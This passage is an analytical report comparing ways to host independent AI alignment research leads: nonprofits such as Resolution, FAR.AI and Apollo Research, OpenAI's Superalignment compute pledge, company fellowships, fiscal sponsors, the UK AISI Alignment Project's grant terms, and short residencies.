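The mathematician Daniel Murfet gave up tenure to direct research at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory is a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn. When Timaeus joined forces with the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, Murfet became one of Resolution's founders. Unlike the MIRI team, he changed hosts without having to look for a new job.

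His move is weak evidence of how many others would make the same choice, because nobody announces the mathematicians who stay in their departments.

High pay can make up for some of the lost security. Before tax, four years on Resolution's level 5 salary of $451,000 pays about as much as twelve years as a professor on $150,000. A researcher who saved the difference could live for several years without a host. She would still struggle to return to a university if she had published little, and a foreign researcher might have to leave the country when her job ended.

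### Leading a team at FAR.AI

FAR.AI recruits new leads into an organisation that already has staff, funders and a compute cluster. Its April 2026 advertisement, *Research Lead*, offers $170,000 to $270,000 a year to someone who will set an agenda and build a team to carry it out, either alone or with an engineering co-lead. Most openings are in areas FAR.AI has chosen, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and the risks of AI persuasion. Senior researchers whose plans fall outside these areas can apply through the "Bring Your Own Agenda" track.

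This is closer to an R00 post than anything Resolution offers. Applicants need a strong research record and some history in AI safety, but they don't need a PhD, and supervising graduate students or fellows counts as leadership experience. They can apply with a finished agenda or with a research area to develop into one in their first months. A postdoc who had supervised two students could plausibly qualify. Applicants without enough leadership experience can join as research scientists on someone else's agenda.

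The selection process takes four to six weeks and about 50 hours of the candidate's time, most of it in a paid five-day trial. The ELLIS institute in Tübingen allowed about six months between advertisement and decision.

A FAR.AI lead also helps direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend her agenda. A new assistant professor would have nothing comparable. FAR.AI promises not to censor its researchers, provided they protect confidential information and make clear whether they are speaking for themselves.

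In return, FAR.AI expects results that AI companies and governments act on, and values publications less. It discourages applicants who prefer elegance to impact or who would rather work alone. Leads can choose their own agenda but may not get the staff to pursue it, because FAR.AI expands only its most promising lines of research. The advertisement gives no minimum team size or length of support. Leads outside the US and Singapore might be contractors, who usually have weaker employment rights.

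FAR.AI has several donors, but its funding may not last any longer than Resolution's. Based on the earlier estimate of its pay, each staff member costs about $318,000 a year, so 40 people cost $12.7 million a year. At that size, the $30 million it announced would last about 28 months. FAR.AI expects its staff to roughly double within eighteen months, according to another of its advertisements, *People Operations Generalist*, and 80 people would spend the same money in about 14 months. FAR.AI may well have other income, so its funding will probably last longer than these estimates.

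### How Apollo Research left its sponsor

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their users or have dangerous abilities. It started in 2023 inside an existing charity, Rethink Priorities. Its launch announcement described it as a fiscally sponsored project with US charitable status. Donors paid Rethink Priorities, which assigned all the money to Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023.

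Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as profit. It expected demand for its safety tests to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply, and it raised money from investors to develop products that monitor AI agents. Philanthropy would continue to pay for its governance work and some of its research.

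The founders took their work with them, but their new company had to pay the nonprofit for the intellectual property that Apollo wanted to transfer, at a value set by an outside firm. At the time of the announcement, Apollo had not settled the details of the nonprofit's future, but it intended to spend the remaining money on the same mission, for example on the science of testing AI models. An alignment lead who leaves a nonprofit to start a company may therefore have to pay for code she wrote herself, so it would be wise to ask who owns it before she signs.

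A researcher who joined Apollo when it was a nonprofit now works alongside a product team at a company with investors. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might make this change. It has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, and a second will join when the board grows to six. These seats protect the organisation's purpose, but they don't guarantee any one lead's agenda. For that, a lead would need a term in her own contract that binds any organisation that takes over from her employer.

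### What a host with three years of money can promise

A host can afford a three-year promise if it sets money aside early. Suppose Resolution had 60 staff, with five directors at level 5 and everyone else at level 3. The table shows the cost of three promises, with payroll taxes and benefits at 20%.

| Promise | Cost | Share of the $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' pay for the five directors | $8.1 million | 7.5% |
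| Six months' severance for the other 55 staff | $7.8 million | 7.2% |
| Six months' compute for everyone, to finish experiments | $5.4 million | 5.0% |
| **Total** | **$21.3 million** | **19.7%** |

If Resolution kept this reserve untouched, the rest of its assured money would fund about 28 months of work at that size, compared with 34 months without a reserve. A host that expects superintelligence within a few years might reasonably refuse to give up six or seven months of research to make its staff feel secure. It could promise less, such as six months' pay for everyone, including directors, which would cost about $9.1 million.

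Giving notice is much cheaper. At 60 staff, Resolution's assured money would fall to a year's spending after about 22 months. If it promised to warn everyone at that point, they would have a year to look for other work, and Resolution would lose almost nothing except a few people who left early. A host that waited until month 30 to warn staff would have only four months of money left, too little to cover six months' severance on top of normal spending.

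Irving wants something like this. He said in an 80,000 Hours interview that Resolution should be set up so that people know they won't "get snap fired with no warning" as AI takes over more of the research, or lose all their resources because the organisation has become confident in another approach. He was describing an intention, but a research lead could ask for the same assurance in her contract, with the number of months specified.

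Nonprofits could also let the funder carry the risk. Suppose a funder supports 20 hosts, each of which would need a $10 million reserve. If every host held its own, $200 million would go unspent. If the funder instead agreed to pay the closing costs of any host it stopped supporting, and it dropped two a year, it would pay $20 million a year and the hosts could spend their grants on research. This would make it more expensive to stop funding poor work, and the funder would have to accept some of that cost, as a university does when it offers a tenure-track post.

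### If the funder leaves

Coefficient Giving is unlikely to run out of money soon. Most of its funds have come from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they had about $21 billion left to give in late 2025, split between his personal fortune and their foundation, and had given more than $600 million in the previous financial year. Resolution's whole grant is less than 1% of that $21 billion. The larger risk is that Coefficient Giving changes its mind, as MIRI did.

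A lead might also worry about publishing results that hurt a company her funder has invested in. Tuna and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and their stake was worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025. They have moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any significant gains go to philanthropy, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. They no longer stand to profit personally, but they would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

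More donors would help, but many of the new ones may depend on the same companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. Resolution also hopes that this money will reach alignment research.

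Suppose a host has five donors, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all five withdraw in the same year is one in 100,000. If all five hold their wealth in the same AI company's shares and withdraw only when the price collapses, the chance is one in ten. A new lead should ask where a nonprofit's donors get their money, as well as how many donors it has.

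If a funder leaves, the team's best protection is to move together. Resolution's grant belongs to the organization, and neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has announced that a director could take part of it elsewhere. A funder could add a clause letting a director who leaves with most of her team take the unspent part of their budget. Resolution would first have to give each area its own budget. It might resist, because it exists partly to let areas share people, tools and security costs, and that sharing would be harder to plan if a director could leave with $10 million. But the clause would give her some of the leverage that an ERC grantee has over her university.

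## Can AI companies host research leads who set their own agenda?

A leading AI company can give a safety research lead more money and better models than a university or nonprofit can. But she keeps her agenda only while the company's executives support it, and no large AI company seems to have published a promise that would bind them to keep supporting it. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to a single problem, but the team it set up for this lasted less than eleven months.

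### What a lead gets and what the company controls

OpenAI's advertised salary for alignment researchers is not much higher than METR's or Resolution's. The bigger difference is equity, which can be worth more than the salary if the company does well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Such offers go to the few people companies expect to find new routes to superintelligence, so they are a poor guide to what a safety lead would earn.

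A research lead inside a company may also be able to study a model while her colleagues are still training it and ask the engineers who built it to change it, which no outside host can promise her.

Her budget is much less secure than an R00, which lasts up to three years. OpenAI reassesses its internal compute budgets every quarter, so a lead there can count on her allocation for about three months. The company can also move her to another project, close her team, or delay papers that may reveal commercial secrets about an unreleased model. These powers would make it hard for a company to qualify as an R00 host.

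### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed this as a meaningful commitment but was deeply sceptical of the research plan.

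The promise was vague about who would get the compute. In the summary of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated it to "this effort", apparently meaning the new team. In the main text, OpenAI dedicated it to solving superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. Other teams' work on that problem could therefore have counted towards the 20%. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT presumably could not, because OpenAI described it as separate.

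The timing was vague too. According to one source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which the table applies to an invented company with 10,000 chips in July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
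| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Most of it in the last year | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1,500 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, the team would get twenty times as much compute in the first year as under the least generous. The pledge covered only the compute secured by July 2023, so it would also shrink as a share of the company's resources as the company added more. If the company grew to 50,000 chips, the team would get at most 4% of them.

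### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI gave it a much smaller allocation from the ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could request extra processors, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although it published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

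In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after this, while another said it had been a problem from the start. Either way, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute.

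Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

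A more precise figure came out in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. That is roughly what the least generous reading of OpenAI's promise would have allowed in the first year, so the company could in theory have been keeping its promise until the month it closed the team.

There is strong evidence that the team got far less than it expected. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise without its allocation records, which it does not seem to have published.

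### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less emphasis on theoretical approaches to future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from either man about the 20%. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research.

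An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gave a fuller defence in 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #16*. He said that the alignment team still exists, is among the company's largest and most compute-rich research programmes, and does much the same work as Superalignment did, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models. He added that when OpenAI dissolves a team, it is usually more because of the people than the team's function.

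He gave no figures, but he may well be right that the work continued. That would do little to reassure a research lead, because a host makes its commitment to the researcher. A university that closed an ERC grantee's group and gave her topic to a colleague would break its agreement with her, no matter how much it then spent on the topic.

### The pledge compared with a host letter

The table compares OpenAI's pledge with a letter that borrows from the R00 and ERC rules.

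| Term | OpenAI's pledge | An enforceable letter |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of an unpublished total | A stated number of processor hours, on a stated type of chip |
| Recipient | A problem that several teams might work on | A named lead |
| Schedule | Over four years, with no yearly minimum | A minimum for each quarter |
| Control | Executives approve each request | The lead decides how to use her allocation |
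| Checking | No published accounts | Regular usage reports to the lead and an outside funder |
| Lead's job | No published guarantee | Salary for a fixed term, whatever happens to the project |
| Publication | A plan to share results broadly | A review with a named reviewer and a deadline |
| Breach | No stated penalty | The company pays the shortfall, and the funder can withhold money |
| Departure | No right to take any of the compute | The lead takes unspent outside money with her |

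AI companies could easily add several of these terms, but the outside funder would be the hardest to copy. A university keeps its promises to an ERC grantee partly because the ERC pays for the work. OpenAI promised its own resources to its own staff, so no outside funder could withhold money when the team ran short.

A company could get around this by paying for compute in advance. Anthropic gives its fellows a compute allowance of $15,000 a month each. At that rate, a team of 25 would need $4.5 million a year, or $18 million over four years. The company could buy that amount in cloud credits and put them in an account that only the lead controlled. The credits wouldn't cover training large models, which is a common reason to join a company. But they would have kept many smaller experiments going while executives argued about the rest, for less than a fifth of one of the signing bonuses Altman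 described.

Leaving was also harder than it is for an ERC grantee. According to Kahn, staff who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement that let the company take back equity they had already earned if they criticised it publicly, and they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was correcting its paperwork. A lead would be wise to have a lawyer read the exit terms before she joins any AI company, since they determine whether she can later speak about a broken promise.

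### Company fellowships for outside researchers

AI companies also fund people they do not employ. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, and its first cohort started in September. Anthropic has run a larger programme since early 2025, with more than 200 fellows so far, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*.

| | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
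| Length | Nearly five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Four months |
| Stipend | Monthly, amount not in the announcement | $3,850 a week for US fellows in the mid-2026 cohorts |
| Compute | API credits, amount not in the announcement | About $15,000 a month |
| Mentoring | From OpenAI staff | From Anthropic researchers |
| Agenda | Fellows work on safety questions, with priority areas that OpenAI sets | Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it |
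| Expected result | A paper, benchmark or dataset | A public output, such as a paper |
| Afterwards | No job promised in the announcement | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |

The stipend figure comes from an earlier Anthropic advertisement. It works out to about $200,000 a year, which is good pay for someone who may have no doctorate or published papers. Over four months, Anthropic would spend about $67,000 on the stipend and $60,000 on compute for each fellow. OpenAI's separate programme for outside researchers offers only up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year.

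Neither fellowship gives a researcher what an R00 host must provide. A fellow has no staff and no say over what happens after the fellowship ends. Anthropic describes its projects as aligned with its research priorities, so a fellow with an unusual agenda would need to find a mentor who already liked it. The programme is better suited to training and recruiting, and it seems to do both well. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, although the earlier advertisement reported that over 80% had produced papers. The figures may measure different things, and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

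Google DeepMind does not seem to run a direct equivalent. Its safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, mentor fellows in London through the separate MATS fellowship, where fellows pick from projects the mentors list, such as studying how character training affects a model with a secret. In June 2026 the company also joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and a UK government research agency in a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The call funds researchers worldwide to study how large numbers of AI systems interact, so they would presumably stay at their own institutions.

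The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker published its investigation. The timing is weak evidence about motive, because a company would need much longer than a few hours to arrange mentors, offices and funding.

### Access or independence

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a gift to the UK-led Alignment Project, argues that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on advanced models and a lot of compute, and that responsible development needs safety work closely tied to building and releasing models. Altman and Brockman made a similar case after Leike left the company, calling for a "harmony of safety and capabilities".

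One Anthropic fellow had this kind of influence by developing a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a handful of example attacks. The company says the method became a key part of the protections on models it releases under its ASL-3 safety standard. A research lead at a university would find it hard to get work into a product that quickly. But this is better evidence for the value of close contact with a company than for being employed by one, since the researcher was on a short fellowship and Anthropic's fellows mostly use public tools.

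OpenAI also concedes that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that conceptual and theoretical ideas may not fit any one organisation's plans. Resolution's founders argue something similar, that company research has narrowed to too few approaches. If both are right, a company is a reasonable host for someone who studies how a new model behaves during training, but not for a mathematician whose proofs may take ten years.

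Critics of the companies doubt that even the first researcher would be free enough. Leike wrote that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he quit because he had gradually lost trust that its leaders would handle advanced AI responsibly. Mowshowitz argues that people funded by an AI company can't be fully objective about it, even if everyone tries hard, and says he declined to invest in Anthropic for this reason. He accepts that OpenAI does worthwhile alignment work but thinks most of it improves present or near-future models, and he doesn't see it as a viable way to align superintelligence.

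An enforceable letter would help with only one of the two objections Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz raise. A guaranteed budget and the right to publish would protect a lead from executives who change their minds, but she would still have a financial interest in the company, which grows with every grant of equity. She could ask for more salary instead of shares, though she would probably give up a lot of money.

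Leike doesn't seem to think companies are the wrong place for safety research. In an endorsement on Anthropic's fellowship page, he calls the programme "an exceptional opportunity". His complaint was about how one company treated his team, and a lead who shares his view would need to compare the terms companies are willing to sign.

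## What can fiscal sponsors, shared offices and short fellowships supply?

A research lead can also combine several organizations instead of relying on a single host. A fiscal sponsor can hold her grant and run her payroll, a shared office can give her a desk, and a short fellowship can pay her while she looks for a longer position. These arrangements are quick to set up and usually leave her in charge of her research. None of them comes with a lasting job, and most depend on money she has to raise herself.

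### How fiscal sponsorship works

Suppose a foundation wants to give a research lead $500,000 to hire two engineers for a year, but will only pay a registered charity. She could set one up, which takes time, or ask an existing charity to receive the money for her.

Convergence Analysis is a US nonprofit that acts as a fiscal sponsor and does its own research on AI safety and governance. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes most of the sponsorship process. After an introductory call with a project lead, Convergence Analysis considers the project's purpose, who is paying for it and whether it has room for her. She gets an answer within two weeks. Convergence Analysis accepts only projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year, start within six months and have strong prospects of funding.

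If the answer is yes, the lead and the sponsor sign an agreement. The foundation pays the grant to the sponsor, which must make sure the money goes to a charitable purpose. The sponsor hires the engineers as employees or contractors, pays their salaries and the project's bills, handles the tax filings and regularly reports how much the project has spent and how much is left. The lead does the research, recruits and manages the team, and raises the next grant.

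Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of the project's spending, or roughly $35,000 on this grant. That is less than half the 15% that the earlier three-year team budget allowed for administration, and far below a university's usual indirect cost rate. But a university also provides a building, and a sponsor that charges 7% probably does little beyond accounts and contracts.

The relationship ends when the project closes, moves to another host or becomes an independent organisation. It matters then that the sponsor, not the lead, holds the money. Convergence Analysis doesn't publish its exit terms, so a lead would have to ask what happens to unspent funds, staff contracts and code. Apollo Research's founders had to pay for intellectual property when they turned their sponsored project into a company.

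### Sponsors that employ the team

Some fiscal sponsors make the project part of their own organisation. They employ the staff, sign the contracts and owe the wages even if a grant arrives late. Others only receive the grant and pass it on to a person or a separate organisation, which must hire its own staff and file its own taxes.

The difference matters most to a researcher without her own company, since a sponsor that only passes on money can't employ her engineers or get anyone a visa. That kind of sponsor suits a team that already has a legal entity but lacks charitable status. Convergence Analysis can put people on its payroll, so it can offer fuller sponsorship.

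The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists at least seven other sponsors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gives operational support, including fiscal sponsorship, to research groups working on existential risk, especially at universities. A professor could keep her post and use BERI for things her university does slowly. Rethink Priorities, where Apollo Research started, offers support services through its Special Projects team so that new initiatives can concentrate on their main work. Players Philanthropy Fund is a general-purpose sponsor with more than 600 projects. SparkWell is meant to house projects temporarily while they learn to run themselves.

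The directory gives no fees for BERI or Rethink Priorities and doesn't specify whether either would employ a lead directly, so Convergence Analysis' 7% is a single price and may not be typical. A lead comparing quotes should check what each percentage applies to, because 7% of spending costs less than 7% of a grant she hasn't fully spent.

### Why independent researchers still need a host

Some funders pay individuals. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a standard agreement for research grants to individuals. But when a lead wants several hundred thousand pounds for a team, the funder often wants an organisation to sign for it.

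The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on aligning and controlling AI. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can come with cloud computing credits and advice from an AISI researcher.

According to AISI's *How to apply* web page, researchers at any university, start-up, nonprofit or "independent team worldwide" can apply, but *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires an applicant to name an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a company. Someone who read only the web page could easily conclude that she didn't need a host.

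Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), independent researchers can apply without a host but can't receive the money without one. The document says AISI will "usually" pair them with a sponsoring organisation that receives and manages the grant, but elsewhere it says only that they "may" get a match, case by case. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host for as long as the grant lasts, so a sponsor that only passes on grants, or hires the researcher as a contractor, would not qualify. A doctoral student whose university doesn't employ her can work on the project but can't lead it.

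She can't use the grant to become her own host either, because AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes the cost of setting up a new entity, including registration and legal fees. The fund covers all eligible costs and lets the host claim 20% of labour costs as overhead without showing calculations. If a team costs £25,000 a month, of which £18,000 is pay, the host can claim £3,600 of that as overhead. A sponsor charging 7% of the total would take £1,750, leaving £1,850 a month for desks.

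The host also accepts terms that give the lead much less security than an ERC grant does. The terms below come from the standard agreement of DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to. They apply only to projects that DSIT itself funds, and other coalition members may set their own.

- The department or the host can end the grant at any time with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks.
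- If the grant ends, the department will not pay the cost of dismissing staff.
- The host may not change the funded work, but the department can change its scope or the amount of money after reasonable written notice.
- The host owns the intellectual property, and the department gets a free licence to use it.

AISI's funding is even less portable. If the lead moves to another university during the project, AISI ends the agreement, whereas the ERC would let her take the rest of the grant with her. AISI recommends that projects it funds directly last four to six months, so few leads would have time to move, though projects that other members fund can last up to two years.

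In the first round, AISI and its partners received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. They shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of the applications. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages £450,000 per project. The three awards that AISI describes in detail went to the nonprofit LawZero, to economists at Yale and MIT, and to physicists at Stanford. AISI doesn't say how many independent researchers won funding.

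AISI promised that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expects to run academic grants. A lead counting on that round would have needed another funder, and perhaps a sponsor willing to wait.

### Finding £50,000 before the first payment

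The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears. Under the department's agreement, the host must pay a cost before claiming it back, and must send each claim by the tenth working day of the following month. The department pays within 30 days of approving the claim.

Suppose a team has a six-month grant of £150,000 and spends £25,000 a month. Its host claims for the first month as soon as it ends. If the department approves the claim almost immediately and takes the full 30 days to pay, the money arrives about two months after work began. By then the host has had to cover £50,000 of spending from other funds.

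| Month | Host pays | Host receives | Host is out of pocket at month end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £25,000 | £0 | £25,000 |
| 2 | £25,000 | £0 | £50,000 |
| 3 to 6, each month | £25,000 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| 7 | £0 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| 8 | £0 | £25,000 | £0 |

The first payment covers only the first month, so the host stays £50,000 short until the work ends and gets the last of its money back about a month later.

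Two months is also close to the best case. If the host files on the last permitted day and the department takes two weeks to approve the claim, the payment arrives near the end of month three and the gap grows to £75,000. The agreement sets a deadline for payment but apparently not for approval.

AISI may consider one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. A host that wants to borrow the money instead needs the department's written consent. Hosts can't rely on either route. AISI's *Grants* describes the same payment rule for its Challenge Fund, which makes awards of £50,000 to £200,000.

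A university can easily cover a £50,000 gap, but two researchers with a new company probably can't, and that is a better reason for them to find a host than the paperwork is. Small sponsors would struggle too. One that hosted ten such teams would need £500,000 in reserve and would earn about £17,500 a month in fees at 7%. It might reasonably turn down a good project because the funder pays late.

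### Programmes with a temporary home

A fiscal sponsor doesn't pay the lead a salary until the lead has raised the money, so several organisations offer funding, a desk or both for a limited time. Company fellowships such as Anthropic's do this too, but fellows work on the company's priorities.

Meridian's programme in Cambridge began as a week of writing grant proposals. In April 2025, Meridian invited about 30 researchers to meet possible collaborators, form teams, and draft and revise proposals for Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for AI safety research, and paid for their accommodation and travel. Anyone who won funding could come back to Cambridge to do the work, and Meridian would help with visas and housing if it had the money.

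The 2026 version provides more of what a host institution does. Meridian offers fiscal sponsorship and automatically considers participants for a visiting post of three to twelve months. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* advertises workspace, regular research management meetings and support towards publication, but mentions no salary. Visitors would presumably live on their own grants, written with Meridian's help.

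Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* in Berkeley works on a similar basis. It provides housing, travel, weekday meals and an office shared with more than 100 researchers to people who work full-time on AI safety.

GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, pays people to start something new. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* role is a fixed twelve-month job with a typical salary of £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. Partner funders add about $150,000 to test the idea, enough to employ a research scientist at FAR.AI's pay for about ten months. GovAI helps founders of nonprofits arrange a fiscal sponsor and takes no stake in what they build. Applicants must show a record of getting things done but don't need a degree.

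The residency suits some alignment leads better than others because the year is meant to end with a launch or a deliberate decision not to launch. GovAI's examples include a company-neutral organisation that tests less advanced AI models, which evaluators often lack the capacity to examine. The residency would be a poor fit for a mathematician who wants three uninterrupted years to work on learning theory.

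Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* runs for longer, between six months and two years. Most participants should need a year, but Coefficient Giving offers up to two to make their income steadier. It aims to match a participant's current salary up to a cap, and pays for computing, coding tools and a place to work. Individuals and teams of up to three can apply.

The program is looking for projects that could grow to $10 million or more, over ten times the value of an R00. The first group will work on the security of advanced AI, including preventing model theft and getting useful work from AI systems that nobody can fully trust. Joining doesn't guarantee funding from Coefficient Giving, which will put each resulting project through its normal review. Participants without a suitable project will get help finding another role.

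Neither GovAI nor Coefficient Giving sponsors visas, though each can support some people who work from elsewhere. GovAI says this is because the job involves building one's own organisation. A foreign researcher who needs a sponsor would have to find one at a university or an employer such as Resolution.

The Foresight Institute provides the most equipment of these hosts but is the least like an employer. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offer researchers grants, office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and time on Foresight's own computing clusters. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Individuals can apply, and Foresight usually pays the whole sum at once, so grantees avoid the cash-flow problem. Decisions take about three months from the deadline, which is 31 October 2026 for the current call.

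Foresight prefers projects that automate work with AI to those with large team budgets. It also requires grantees to release their code, data and results openly, which could be awkward for alignment work that might help someone misuse a model. Foresight allows up to 10% for overheads, enough to cover a sponsor's 7% fee, but most of its grants would not meet Convergence Analysis' $100,000 minimum on their own.

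### The seven parts compared

| | Convergence Analysis | Meridian | GovAI | Navigators | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and salary | Pays the team from the lead's own grants | Visiting post of 3–12 months, no salary advertised | 12-month job | Matched salary for 6–24 months, up to a cap | None, though a grant might cover pay |
| Starting money | None | Help with grant proposals | About $150,000 | Research expenses, with no promise of a project grant | Typically $30,000–$100,000 |
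| Space and facilities | None | Workspace | Access to colleagues, and a coworking budget for remote staff | Coworking space and compute | Offices and compute |
| Protected time | No promise | No other duties advertised | A year for the new project | The whole programme | No promise |
| Authority | Lead runs the research and the team | Own project | Own project, with regular advice | Own plan, within the funder's theme | Own project, within the call's themes |
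| Administration | Payroll, accounts and filings | Fiscal sponsorship and research management | Help finding a sponsor | Planning advice | Up to 10% of direct costs |
| Freedom to leave with the grant | No published terms | No published terms | No stake in the new organisation | No published terms | No published terms |

Authority is the easiest thing for these organisations to give, because they have no laboratory head or product team whose work the lead might have to join. A lead could also combine their support. She might spend a year as a Navigator, win a large grant during that time, and then have a sponsor employ her team while they worked from a shared office. If the sponsor agreed to fair exit terms, she would have all seven parts on paper, but she would be negotiating with three or four organisations, and none of them would be responsible for her if the grant ran out.

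### What participants did next

The best figure comes from a MATS staff member who criticised Meridian's first programme. In a reply to Meridian's announcement, they wrote that on average 81% of MATS alumni who applied for money for independent research had got it, either as grants from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund or through equivalent contract work at an AI company.

This suggests that capable newcomers can often win a first grant without a week of training in how to apply. The figure doesn't show whether they found a host or what they were doing two years later. It also leaves out alumni who never applied and counts contract work as a success. MATS has an interest in its alumni looking successful, though the writer was using the number to argue that grants weren't the main problem.

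He asked Meridian where its grantees would work and who would employ them once their research ended. Safety offices already seemed overcrowded, and he thought most researchers would achieve more as employees of an effective organisation than on their own. Meridian replied that Cambridge had plenty of space. It said it planned to provide mentoring beyond the first week and hoped to eventually offer stable, funded visiting posts. Meridian now has a visiting post, but still does not promise pay in the advertisement.

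Meridian reports that visitors accomplish more in a few months there than in a year of working alone. Its advertisement supports this with praise from two people who visited in autumn 2025, one of whom mentions useful help with grant writing and publication. This is weak evidence, because organisations quote their satisfied visitors.

GovAI names two organisations founded by alumni of its programmes: Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which runs international discussions on AI safety. Neither came out of its new residency. It is too early to know the success rate of the residency or of Navigators, which is still recruiting its first group. Foresight publishes a list of people it has funded, and many of the earlier ones already had a host, such as professors at Harvard and ETH Zurich and the head of FAR.AI.

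There is even less evidence about sponsorships that went wrong. Nobody seems to have published a count of alignment projects that a sponsor dropped, or that lost their sponsor when it closed. MIRI's decision not to manage donations for its departing agent foundations team is similar, but there MIRI declined to become a sponsor at all. Convergence Analysis names three past and present projects without saying which have left or why. A project lead about to hand over a $500,000 grant could ask to speak to the lead of a project that left, and ask whether the sponsor keeps each project's money separate from its own.
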